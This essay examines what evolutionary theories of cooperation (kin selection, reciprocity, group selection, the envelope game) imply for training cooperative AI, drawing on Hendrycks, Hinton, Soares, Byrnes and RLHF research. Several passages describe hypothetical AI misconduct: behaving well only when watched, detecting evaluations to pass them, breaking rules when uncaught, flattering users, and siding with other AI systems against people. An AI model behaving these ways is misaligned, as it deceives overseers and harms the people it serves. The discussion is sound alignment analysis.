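# What the evolution of cooperation suggests for instilling cooperative values in AI

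## How evolution produces cooperation, and why this might bear on AI

In evolutionary biology, cooperation means giving something up so that another individual benefits. It is common in nature. Female lions suckle one another's young, sterile worker ants spend their lives tending a queen's offspring, and people give money to strangers they will never meet. Biologists since Darwin have tried to explain why natural selection, which favours traits that leave the most descendants, has not eliminated such behaviour. Their explanations now interest people who build AI, because AI systems increasingly act on people's behalf and deal with one another. Some researchers think that the pressures that made animals cooperate could make these systems reliably cooperative too. The same biology worries others, because evolved cooperation is usually conditional.

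### The puzzle of costly help

A thought experiment in *The evolution of cooperation*, a John Templeton Foundation white paper, shows why cooperation is hard to evolve. A population of spiders gathers food into a common pot that they all eat from. Then a mutant appears that eats but never gathers. It saves energy and runs fewer risks, so it has more offspring, and they inherit its habit. After enough generations, no spider gathers food. Every spider would have been better off if they had all kept gathering, but spiders can't foresee this, and selection favors whatever produces more offspring at the time.

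Game theorists strip this situation down to two players and call it the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a cooperator as someone who pays a cost c for another individual to receive a benefit b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

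| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Since defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does, two players who both see this end up with 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

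In an evolving population, the game's payoffs represent offspring. Nowak gives formulas for the average payoffs when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With 51 cooperators and 50 defectors, a cooperator averages 0.5 per encounter and a defector 1.53, so defectors become more common. When only 11 of the 101 are cooperators, a cooperator averages −0.7 and a defector 0.33. Both do worse than before, but defectors still have the advantage. Selection eventually leaves only defectors, who average 0, whereas a population of only cooperators would average 2.

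### Mechanisms that make helping pay

Cooperators lose in this calculation mainly because it assumes that partners meet at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* works through a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and finds that cooperators can win only if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. In the extreme case, where cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors only defectors, the cooperators get 2 each and the defectors get nothing. Biologists have described several arrangements that make cooperators more likely to meet each other, each with a numerical threshold that depends on the ratio of cost to benefit.

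Kin selection works through shared genes. A gene that leads a bird to feed its sister's chicks leaves the bird with fewer offspring of its own, but the chicks may well carry the same gene, so it can still spread. The chance that two relatives share the gene rises with their relatedness r, which is ½ between full siblings and ⅛ between cousins. In various bird species, as the theory predicts, "helpers" at the nest assist relatives much more often than unrelated pairs. The birds need not recognise their kin. An instinct to feed whatever is in their own nest is enough, since the chicks there are usually theirs. Cuckoos exploit this instinct by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

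Direct reciprocity can work between unrelated individuals if they are likely to meet again and can return each other's help. Vampire bats are the standard example. A bat that has failed to feed begs at the roost, a roost mate regurgitates some of its blood meal, and the bats remember who helped. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players collect 20 points each over ten rounds, while a constant defector playing against tit-for-tat collects 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. But as Nowak points out, a single accidental defection sets off a long run of retaliation, and more forgiving strategies cope better. In *Why We Help*, published in Scientific American, Nowak describes simulations in which whole populations moved from defection to cooperation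 and back again.

People often help someone who will never be able to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity explains how the helper can still benefit. Helping earns them a good reputation, and third parties then help them. Nowak likens direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. Indirect reciprocity depends on information spreading, and Nowak thinks this is why humans, who have language and gossip, practise it far more than other animals. The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave players €40 each and asked them to pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of €120, everyone lost whatever they had left. Players gave more when the others could see their contributions.

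In all of these cases, an individual responds to the partner it happens to have. With partner choice, it can leave and find another. A forager who can pick a hunting companion will pick one who shares the catch, and a hunter known for keeping the meat will hunt alone. Biologists call it a biological market when many individuals compete for partners by what they offer. Nowak's list of five mechanisms doesn't include partner choice. It instead includes network reciprocity, in which cooperators persist by living in clusters and mostly helping one another.

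Biologists argue about group selection more than any other mechanism. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, which warns the others but draws attention to the caller. Within any one group, a silent monkey does better than a caller, but a group with many callers may outlast a group with few. Darwin suggested that self-sacrifice arose in humans this way, because tribes whose members stood by one another defeated other tribes. From the 1960s, most biologists thought the effect was weak, because free-riding can spread through a group of altruists from a single free-rider, and groups die out much more slowly than individuals do. Newer versions of the theory have revived it, though they are mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases.

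These mechanisms differ in where the benefits of helping go. Under reciprocity, reputation and partner choice, they return to the helper. Under kin selection, they go to copies of the helper's genes in its relatives, and under group selection, to the helper's group, often at the expense of neighbouring groups. Anyone applying one of these mechanisms to AI has to ask where the benefits would go.

### Why selection favoured a trait, and what moves the creature that has it

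Maternal love spread because it helped mothers pass on their genes. But that is not why mothers love their children, since most mothers in history had never heard of genes. Biologists distinguish ultimate questions, about why a trait evolved, from proximate questions, about how it works in the living animal.

In *Is Science Killing The Soul*, Dawkins and Pinker discuss the fear that an evolutionary explanation of parental love makes that love a sham. Pinker, a psychologist, attributes the fear to a misreading of Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene". Genes have no motives, and the phrase is a device for predicting which genes will spread. In this metaphorical sense, the "selfish" thing for a gene to do may be to build a brain that is not selfish at any level. On this view, parental love is real, and the selfishness of genes explains why it exists.

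Helpful behaviour does not prove a caring motive either. Biologists classify an act as altruistic by its consequences for reproduction, regardless of intentions, so their best examples include sterile ants, which presumably intend nothing. A motive can also persist in circumstances where it no longer has the effect that selection favoured it for. An article in Discover argues against the idea that the brain is built to maximise offspring by pointing out that people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. Evolution gave people desires that used to go along with having descendants, and people kept those desires when the two became less closely linked.

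An AI system that learned to cooperate because cooperation scored well might develop something like a mother's attachment to her child, which would last after the scoring stopped. It might equally come to rely on a crude cue that happened to work in training, like a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick. Or it might cooperate only to get a high score. All three would produce the same behaviour as long as conditions stayed the same. Whether selection ever produces real concern for others is also disputed.

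### What plays the part of selection in AI

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that these differences are linked to reproductive success, and that they are inherited. It does not require genes. Broadly defined, a selection pressure is any process that makes some behaviours spread or persist more than others. AI systems face such pressures in training, when developers choose which models to keep, and in the market.

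In reinforcement learning, a program gives a model's behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together, and each one's outcome depends on what the others do. A designer can have the agents play the prisoner's dilemma, with 3, 2, 0 and −1 as the rewards. After training, developers compare the versions, release some, drop the rest, and often build the next model on one they kept. Users then adopt or abandon the products, and competitors imitate the ones that sell.

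The comparison with evolution is loosest for training. A spider population evolves because some spiders leave more young than others, while each spider keeps the genes it started with. Training usually changes a single model repeatedly, and no rival needs to die out. The designer also decides what to reward and can reward cooperation directly, whereas nobody did this when spiders first evolved to cooperate. This makes training, and the developer's later choice among models, more like animal breeding than evolution in the wild. It also means that the puzzle of why individuals help others to their own disadvantage need not arise in training unless the designer builds it in.

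Adoption by users is closer to natural selection, since no single person sets the criterion. Hendrycks (2023) warns about this kind of pressure in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where it comes from companies and armies that compete and copy one another's more successful systems. One hypothetical example in the paper compares an agent that must never break the law with an agent that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will generally do better, and its owner's competitors will want one like it. It spreads for the same reason as the mutant spider, and a well-meaning developer can prevent this only in its own models.

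AI systems differ from animals in two further ways. A company can run thousands of exact copies of one model, which are more alike than any pair of siblings but share no ancestry with their users. This makes kin selection among AI systems easier to imagine than kin selection in favour of people. A large language model also learns from an enormous body of human writing, including much about fairness and promises, before anyone rewards it for cooperating. This gives AI a head start over animals, because evolution had to produce the first cooperators without any such material.

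### The hope and the three worries

Some people who look to evolution want to recreate the process. Emmett Shear, who founded the San Francisco start-up Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, told Core Memory that general principles govern how any group of learning agents, including ant colonies and the cells of a body, comes to cooperate. Softmax calls its aim "organic alignment". It runs multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds where every agent has to learn its role from the others, which the company believes requires a learning process "as powerful as evolution or culture".

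Others would copy one of evolution's products rather than repeat the process. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed in August 2025 that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her baby. A mother is far more capable than her baby, yet its crying can direct what she does. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton thinks that even an AI able to rewrite its own code should be built not to want to remove its maternal instinct, just as a mother who longs for sleep would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has a reliable method to carry it out, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026).

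Maternal care is an awkward example because it comes from kin selection, and an AI is not our kin. Anyone who wants a machine to have the instinct would have to instil it by other means and maintain it without the shared genes that maintained it in animals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a partial answer in his 2025 response to Hinton. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he noted that parental instincts also lead humans and many other animals to protect and nurture helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. An instinct can thus extend beyond the kin for whom it evolved, but it does so inconsistently, since animals may also eat the species they sometimes nurture.

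The worries begin from the mechanisms themselves, and Hendrycks sets out all three.

Reciprocity gives an AI reason to cooperate with people only while they can do something for it in return. In the payoffs above, cooperating with a partner who has nothing to give lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings nothing back, so a strategy that cooperates only to get something back will stop. Hendrycks draws a comparison with ravens, with which we have no strong reciprocal relationship and rarely cooperate. AI systems might continue to reciprocate with one another but stop cooperating with people.

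Kin selection and group selection favour an in-group. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops without mercy. If AI systems developed loyalties by a similar route, they would most naturally be loyal to other AI systems, and people may find themselves in the out-group. Hendrycks remarks that humans are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we would not like to be treated as we treat cows.

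The remaining worry is that the agent would cooperate for its own benefit. Milinski's players were more generous when others could see what they gave, and an agent shaped by selection for a good reputation may behave well only when it is being watched. Hinton similarly fears that an AI system might detect that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour to pass. He calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that rigged its emissions tests.

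Hendrycks's argument is stronger on which systems would spread under unchecked competition than on what any particular system would care about, because the mother's case shows that a self-serving evolutionary history can produce an unselfish motive. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as settled either, and places more hope in deliberate measures, such as well-designed incentives and an artificial conscience, than in reciprocity or kinship arising on their own.

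## Choosing the aim: a cooperative strategy or concern for others

A designer who wants a cooperative AI has to choose between an agent that helps others because doing so serves its own goals and one that values other people's welfare for its own sake, as a mother values her child's. In most everyday dealings nobody could tell the two apart, since both would keep promises and return favours.

A cooperative strategy and concern for others lead to different behaviour when helping no longer benefits the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperating lowers an agent's own score by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. An agent that cares only about its own score will defect in a single round with a stranger. It will also defect in what it knows to be the last round, when nobody can find out, or when its partner has become too weak to return a favour or punish a betrayal. An agent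 that counts each point its partner gains as half a point of its own has reason to cooperate in all these cases, because it gives up 1 and values the partner's gain at 1.5. Any weight above one third would be enough.

Strategic cooperation is still easier to specify, and it may be all that people need where laws, contracts and repeat business keep cooperation profitable. Concern for others can also be dangerous. Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts as a possible starting point for AI design, warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that a powerful AI that simply wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks such an AI would also need something like the pride people take in being honest and helpful.

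Even in people, strategic motives and concern for others are hard to separate. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which looks like strategy. But he also observes that people can care how they would appear to a cartoon character, even though it could never catch them.

### Why evolution may have produced feelings

The mechanisms in the previous section explain why helping can benefit the helper, but not what the helper thinks or feels. Much of evolutionary game theory is neutral at best on whether individuals understand the game they are playing, according to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. People feel friendship, guilt and love, even though a creature that could work out exactly when helping benefits it ought to do better than one moved by affection, because it would avoid giving help that is never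 returned.

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that someone who makes up for a misdeed out of calculation, without any feeling, deserves distrust, because the same calculation may lead them to cheat next time, when they are less likely to be caught. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this intuition as a game.

In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the size of her temptation to defect, which is usually small and occasionally large. She chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

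If player 1 cooperates, player 1 earns a and player 2 earns b. If player 1 defects, player 1 earns either c_l, with probability p, or the larger c_h, and both are more than a. Player 2 then gets a negative payoff d, which is low enough that pb + (1−p)d < 0. Player 2 would therefore rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low (c_l).

A relationship in which player 1 always cooperates is worth a/(1−w) to her. Suppose player 2 will leave as soon as she opens an envelope. Never looking is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if

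a/(1−w) ≥ p·c_l + (1−p)·c_h.

The right-hand side is the average temptation. Only the average matters, because once she has looked the relationship is over and she may as well defect whatever the envelope holds. If player 2 objects only to defection, she is free to look, and steady cooperation is an equilibrium only if the relationship is worth more to her than the largest temptation:

a/(1−w) ≥ c_h.

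A made-up example shows the gap between these conditions. Let a = 1 and w = 0.8, so the relationship is worth 5. Let the temptation be 2 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, which averages 2.8. With a partner who leaves when she looks, player 1 earns 5 by never looking and at most 2.8 on average by betraying him. With a partner who tolerates looking, she earns about 6.8 on average by cooperating until a big temptation comes along and then taking it. If player 2 gains 1 each time she cooperates and loses 20 when she defects, he loses about 3.9 on average, whereas he would gain 5 if she always cooperated. He therefore has good reason to mind when she looks, even if she then cooperates.

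Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that began with random mixtures of strategies, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. Depending on the payoffs and the starting mixture, some populations settled on cooperating without looking. Others settled on a mix of lookers and non-lookers who all cooperated, with partners who punished only defection. Still others ended in universal defection, which is always an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how uncalculating cooperation could spread, but not that it had to.

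People do seem to care whether others look at what cooperating will require before they agree to it. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper impresses us more than one who asks how many pages it has. In one experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite, subjects thought better of people who returned a lost wallet without hesitation than of people who hesitated. Saving effort is a simpler explanation for cooperating without calculating, since cooperation is usually worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why observers would hold hesitation against anyone. Later experiments have also given some evidence that people don't cooperate this way only to save effort.

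The economist Robert Frank had already offered a related account of love in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that people in love visibly commit to staying with their partners, which makes them worth choosing. Critics objected that someone could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that nobody can weigh the downsides of staying while appearing not to. People who are calculating tend to reveal it through the questions they ask, slower answers, wider pupils or a blush. Whether anyone can fake love while considering alternatives remains an open question.

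An AI has no pupils or blushes for a partner to read. A reasoning model's written steps might provide similar evidence, but only if they reveal what actually determines its answer. The partner must also be able to leave, which people may find hard once they depend on a system. Finally, the game rewards player 1 for ignoring what it stands to lose, and it would earn the same 5 points whether it did so out of love, a taboo or a stubborn principle.

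### Soares's argument against expecting kindness from training

If evolution gave people real concern for others because it made them better partners, training an AI among other agents might do the same. *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, states this hope fairly before rejecting it. In the hopeful scenario, a young AI grows up among agents with desires of their own, and training rewards it for playing nicely with them and penalises it for crossing them. Perhaps few kinds of mind do well under those conditions, and perhaps one common kind makes kindness one of its core goals, as humans seem to have done. Sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, which supports this idea. People can often spot those who want to make deals without really caring, who then do less well. Such an AI would not need to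 share our taste in art or jokes, as long as it cared about what others want.

The envelope game makes the hope more credible. The equations behind the simulations describe reinforcement learning as well as genetic evolution, so learning agents could also drift towards cooperating without calculation if their partners can detect calculation. Soares still thinks the hope is mistaken, for four reasons.

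He begins by suggesting that kindness presumably helped our ancestors win trust and form alliances. But an agent could also win trust with a long record of honesty, by having a mind that others can read, or by merging with its allies. The envelope game supports him, since player 2 needs a partner who won't look, whether or not that partner loves him. In the essay's discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter questioned the word "presumably". Nobody has shown how kindness helped people form alliances, and parts of it may have been essential. Still, a designer who rewards successful alliances has no particular reason to expect kindness to appear rather than one of these other ways to win trust.

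Soares also thinks many details of human kindness could easily have turned out differently. Agents that adopt some of their partners' goals can differ in how strongly they adopt them, how long they keep them, and how they defend against fakers. Power corrupts humans, but an AI might go bad in response to a trigger that no human would react to, and nobody would know to guard against it.

One reader objected that kindness appears often and reliably in nature, so "Niceness is contingent" would be a better title. The vampire bats and nest helpers described earlier support this objection, but they also show that animal helpfulness is usually narrow. And animal brains are far more like one another than like any computer program. John Wentworth, one of the people whose views Soares had in mind, replied more cautiously in the same discussion. He suspects that kindness and cooperation are more likely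 than human values as a whole to be "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds would arrive at independently. But he isn't confident of this, and he accepts that the human versions may suit only a world made up mostly of human minds.

A language model doesn't have to arrive at the concept independently, because the concept appears throughout its training text. As another commenter put it, an alien that dealt with humans would soon form an idea of the human shape, even if it would never have imagined one unprompted. This somewhat weakens the argument about detail, since a designer could try to direct the AI towards a concept it already has. The designer would still have to get the AI to value what the concept describes.

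Another difficulty is that the rewards that teach a child empathy could teach an AI something else. Soares finds it plausible that people use the same mental machinery to model others as to model themselves, which would make it easy for the thought of someone else's pain to hurt. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to pain, or may represent people in quite a different format from itself. Soares admits that this account of empathy may be wrong. His broader claim is that AI minds will work differently from human minds, and that most such differences will change what an agent learns.

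A reviewer of several essays on shard theory, an account of how learning from rewards forms an agent's values, replied that designers can use this objection to work out what to look for. If caring about others depends on modelling them with the circuits one uses for oneself, designers will have to build AI that way. The reply is fair, provided that someone can find out which features matter, but so far nobody has a reliable list.

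Finally, Soares argues that even if kindness were successfully instilled in an AI, it might not survive the AI's own thinking. Suppose the AI notices that it feels kindly only towards people its camera can see. A person who noticed this might conclude that distant people matter too, but the AI might resolve the inconsistency by dropping the kindness altogether, especially if its abstract reasoning about game theory already favors something harsher. Reflection can lead someone to act on a weak motive over a strong one. Soares describes a person who greatly enjoys sneering at a rival group but eventually gives up the habit because of a slight doubt about it.

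Several commenters accepted the danger but disputed how general it is. An agent that values altruism, and also approves of valuing it, will try to avoid any change of mind that it foresees would remove its altruism. That approval would have to be in place before the agent starts revising its goals. Another commenter asked why small differences in how an agent reflects should usually have such large effects. Soares's examples illustrate this sensitivity but don't establish it. A purely strategic agent has no kindness to lose, but it offers no protection either, because better reasoning will also help it find occasions when it would benefit from betrayal.

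### Copying the mechanism without repeating the process

Much of this dispute turns on what counts as the equivalent of evolution. Over many generations, evolution shaped the innate drives that make some experiences rewarding to a human brain. A child then learns from those rewards within a single lifetime. Training an AI is more like the child's learning, since it usually changes a single model. Byrnes points out that the supporters of shard theory have this comparison in mind, and that they published an essay called "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

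A designer could imitate evolution with an automated search that generates many AI systems, puts them in an environment where several can benefit from cooperating, and keeps the most successful designs. Nobody would have to understand what drives those systems. Byrnes agrees with Soares that this blind search is a bad way to get a kind AI. The shard theory reviewer calls it doomed because nearly all of its many possible outcomes would be ruinous. The search is also unnecessary, because an engineer who works out how human social instincts operate can build something similar without repeating the process that produced them.

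This is a good answer to the claim that human kindness depended on the accidents of our ancestors' environment. Those accidents affected kindness by shaping the brain, which we can study. But the answer only helps if that research succeeds. Byrnes spent years on the question before he proposed a sketch of the relevant brain circuits in 2024, and in 2026 he still calls it an unsolved problem to design a reward that would give an AI good social motives.

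He also does not want to copy human instincts exactly. They develop in a human body and culture, at human speed, and some of them, such as bloodlust and status-seeking, would be unwelcome in a machine. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* argues that designers could not skip the instincts and raise an AI in a loving family instead, because upbringing works on children who already have drives for it to work on. The essay also describes another path, in which designers decide specifically what the AI should be trying to do and build it to do that. This is the main alternative for anyone who doubts that social instincts can be transplanted.

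### Whether competition would favour selfish systems anyway

Even if one developer succeeded, the competition between companies would continue. Hendrycks expects this competition to make the most influential AI systems selfish, as less altruistic designs outcompete more altruistic ones. This could happen quickly, because AI systems that design their successors might go through many generations in minutes.

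He worries that the mechanisms behind animal cooperation might work among AI systems but leave people out. Kin selection shows this most clearly. It favours helping only when relatedness (r) is greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit (c/b). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, r would have to exceed one third. Identical copies of a model would easily exceed that if shared design counts as relatedness, but people and AI systems are barely related. Group selection would favour a mixed group of people and AI systems only if it did better than the AI systems would on their own, so the people would have to contribute something.

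A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Genes spread locally, so our ancestors mostly met others who behaved as they did, and met them repeatedly. A powerful AI will not share this kind of history with us, and has little reason to expect that we will choose as it does.

Hendrycks separately considers the idea that a more intelligent AI will simply become more moral. For this to protect people, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for people when an AI applied them, and the AI would have to act on them. He grants that all this is possible, but wouldn't bet humanity's future on it. An AI convinced that it should maximise total pleasure might decide to replace people with machines that experience pleasure more efficiently. An AI that followed Kant might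 refuse to lie to us or kill us but still not care whether our lives went well.

As Hendrycks points out, companies copy successful systems, which selects among AI designs after people have made them. This answers the optimists' argument, which *The Selfish Machine* describes, that since natural selection won't have made AI, there is no reason to expect it to want dominance.

A better objection rests on the earlier distinction between why a trait spreads and what motivates the creature that has it. A babysitter who works only for the money has selfish motives, even if the work leaves her with fewer children of her own and helps someone else's to survive. Conversely, caring about people can help an AI system spread, if people keep the systems that care about them and shut down those that don't. Hendrycks's agent that breaks the law when it won't be caught has more options than one that never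 breaks it. But player 1 also has more options if she opens the envelope, and she does worse when her partner can see her open it. How far competition favours selfish AI therefore depends heavily on whether people can detect a selfish system and are free to stop using it.

Hendrycks may also underrate group selection. Free-riders can undo a group of altruistic animals, either by faking altruism to get in or by being born to altruistic parents through mutation. AI systems that could read one another's code might recognise fakers, and an altruistic system would have reason to make sure that any system it built shared its goals. Groups of altruists could then stay intact and outperform groups of egoists. Reading code well enough to recognise fakers would be hard, though. Developers don't fully understand how their own models work, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that a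 machine in a network can lie about what code it is running, while thorough checking takes a lot of energy. Even if altruistic groups did succeed, people would benefit only if the altruists' concern extended to them.

Hendrycks places some hope in incentives, an artificial conscience, and what anthropologists call reverse-dominance hierarchies, in which cooperators band together to stop defectors from exploiting them. None of the three is reliable alone, and he recommends combining several safeguards so that each covers gaps in the others.

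Incentives suit a designer who wants a cooperative strategy, but they can go badly wrong. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. It kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people realised that it was pushing the children into the river. A conscience is closer to concern for others. In people it consists of norms they have made their own, and in an AI it might be an internal system that blocks harmful plans. Reverse dominance would need AI systems willing to join people in restraining a dangerous one. Strategic agents might do so as long as the dangerous system threatened them too. But if it threatened only people and offered the other AI systems a share of the gains, people would need allies that cared about them.

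## Checking whether a training environment meets the conditions for cooperation

An evolutionary approach needs a training environment in which cooperating is advantageous, whether the designer wants a cooperative strategy or real concern for others. The designer can check this before training by calculating the thresholds for Nowak's five mechanisms from the benefit b and cost c of helping in the proposed environment.

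### Nowak's five conditions

The condition for direct reciprocity takes only a few lines to derive. Let w be the chance that two players who have just played will play another round, so that a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Nowak sets tit-for-tat against a player who always defects. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c each in every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − w). The constant defector earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defection therefore can't spread among tit-for-tat players as long as

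(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to exceed 1/3, so each pair must play more than 1.5 rounds on average.

Meeting this condition means only that tit-for-tat can persist once it is common, which doesn't guarantee cooperation. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses 1 to each new partner, while the defectors get 0 from one another, so it dies out however large w is. Tit-for-tat players score higher than defectors only when they make up more than half of the population if w = 0.5, or more than one in eighteen if w = 0.9. A designer therefore has to check which strategies the agents start with as well as how often they meet.

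The other four conditions have the same form:

| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | chance of another round, w > c/b | w above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | chance of knowing a partner's reputation, q > c/b | q above 1/3 |
| Kin selection | relatedness, r > c/b | r above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | average number of neighbours, k < b/c | fewer than 3 neighbours |
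| Group selection | maximum group size n and number of groups m, 1 + n/m < b/c | n less than twice m |

The condition on reputation comes from a similar comparison. Among cooperators who refuse to help known defectors, a cooperator earns 2 per encounter. A defector earns 3 only from partners who don't know its reputation, so it averages 3(1 − q), which is less than 2 when q is above 1/3. The calculation treats every reputation as either good or bad. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had yet exactly analyzed the realistic case, where people hold different opinions of the same person because each has incomplete information.

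Relatedness can matter even among individuals who aren't relatives. In one version of the derivation, r is the share of an individual's encounters that are with others who use the same strategy, while the remaining encounters are random. A designer could create this kind of relatedness by pairing individuals that use the same strategy in more than a third of encounters.

The last two conditions are demanding when the benefit of helping is only three times its cost (b/c = 3). Each agent must have fewer than three neighbours, which requires something like a ring where each agent deals only with the two beside it. Group selection works in Nowak's model because groups that grow large enough can split in two, and each split eliminates another group. Twenty groups of up to 30 members would meet the condition, since 1 + 30/20 is 2.5, but ten groups of 30 would not. If a group also accepts µ migrants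 on average during its existence, b/c has to exceed 1 + µ + n/m, so each of the twenty groups would have to average fewer than 0.5 migrants. An environment that reshuffles its agents after every episode would fall far short of this condition. Both results also assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on who reproduces.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat b and c as fixed and equal for everyone. Nowak points out that direct reciprocity requires each side's help to be worth more to the recipient than it costs the donor. Suppose helping still costs an agent 1, but its weaker partner can return help worth only 1.2 instead of 3. By the same derivation, w must then exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If the partner's help is worth 1 or less, no value of w is enough. Hendrycks expects people to become this kind of partner to an advanced AI. Any list of conditions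 should therefore include rough equality and interdependence, even though the formulas have no variable for either.

Deception lowers the effective value of q, because the formula counts how often players know a partner's reputation and assumes that the reputation is accurate. If players have information about 60 percent of their partners, but half of the defectors have a good reputation, the information stops only 30 percent of the defectors' attempts. This is below the required third, although a measure of how often players have information, accurate or not, would put the environment well above it.

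Nowak's repeated game also keeps two players together until chance separates them, so a player can punish a cheat only by ceasing to help. Being free to leave gives the victim a stronger sanction, as in the envelope game, where player 2's readiness to walk out kept player 1 from looking. But a cheat can leave too, and if it can immediately find a new partner who knows nothing about it, easy exits help it more than they help its victims. Leaving works as a sanction when good partners are worth keeping and new partners can find out how a player behaved before.

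Finally, a long life among known partners requires both a high w and the ability to recognise former partners. An agent without that ability is in effect always meeting strangers. If both players know which round is last, they also have reason to defect early, because expecting defection in the last round gives them reason to defect in the one before, and so on back to the first. An environment meant to reward long relationships should therefore end them unpredictably.

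### Pretraining on human text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it written by people. None of the five conditions holds, because the model has nobody to cooperate with, so it gives up nothing and has no partner to meet again. Training rewards accurate prediction equally whether the text is a swindler's letter or a letter of thanks.

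Pretraining copies the products of human cooperation without repeating the process that made them. People wrote apologies, contracts and complaints about dishonest traders because they had partners to keep and reputations to lose. A model can learn to write the same things without having either. Pretraining is still useful to a designer because the model can already describe tit-for-tat and play it when asked. Later training therefore doesn't have to begin with a population of constant defectors, in which direct reciprocity can't get started. Choosing different texts would change which behaviour the model imitates, but it wouldn't give the model a reason to keep cooperating when that means giving something up.

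### Training on approval

Next, people or another AI model compare the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are human. It resembles indirect reciprocity, since a judge sees the behaviour and a good opinion brings a reward. The judge sees every answer it scores, so q looks as high as it could be.

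However, the judge only knows how an answer looks, and a flattering answer may look better than a helpful one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". The judge also usually doesn't depend on the advice, so there is none of the interdependence that would expose bad advice among friends.

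Designers can fix part of this. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025), in *RLHS*, trace the problem to judges having to predict how an answer will turn out when the answer can influence their prediction. For example, a shop assistant who falsely promises that a product has some feature will please the customer until the product arrives. In their method, the judge scores an answer only after seeing its simulated consequences. In tests on simulated advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, it produced substantially better alignment than ordinary human feedback. In terms of the earlier conditions, the method makes the information behind a reputation more accurate, but it doesn't give the model a partner or require it to give anything up to help.

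A judge can also be biased towards one model. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, examines this with a game between two populations of models that compete for a judge's approval. Each model gives either an aligned or a misaligned answer. When one answer is aligned and the other isn't, the judge picks the aligned one, apart from a small chance ε of a mistake. When both answers are of the same kind, the judge's leanings decide. The populations then change by replicator dynamics, a standard equation for selection. If p is the share of a population that gives aligned answers,

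rate of change of p = p × (payoff of aligned answers − average payoff in the population).

Behaviour that earns more than the average spreads without any model having to reason. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the judge has no favourite. Against an aligned answer, another aligned answer wins half the time and a misaligned one wins only a tenth of the time, so both populations become aligned.

Suppose the judge dislikes one model's style so much that its aligned answers beat the other model's aligned answers only 5 percent of the time. Its misaligned answers would win 10 percent of the time because the judge makes mistakes, so they spread. Mattsson concludes that the disliked population becomes misaligned while the other stays aligned.

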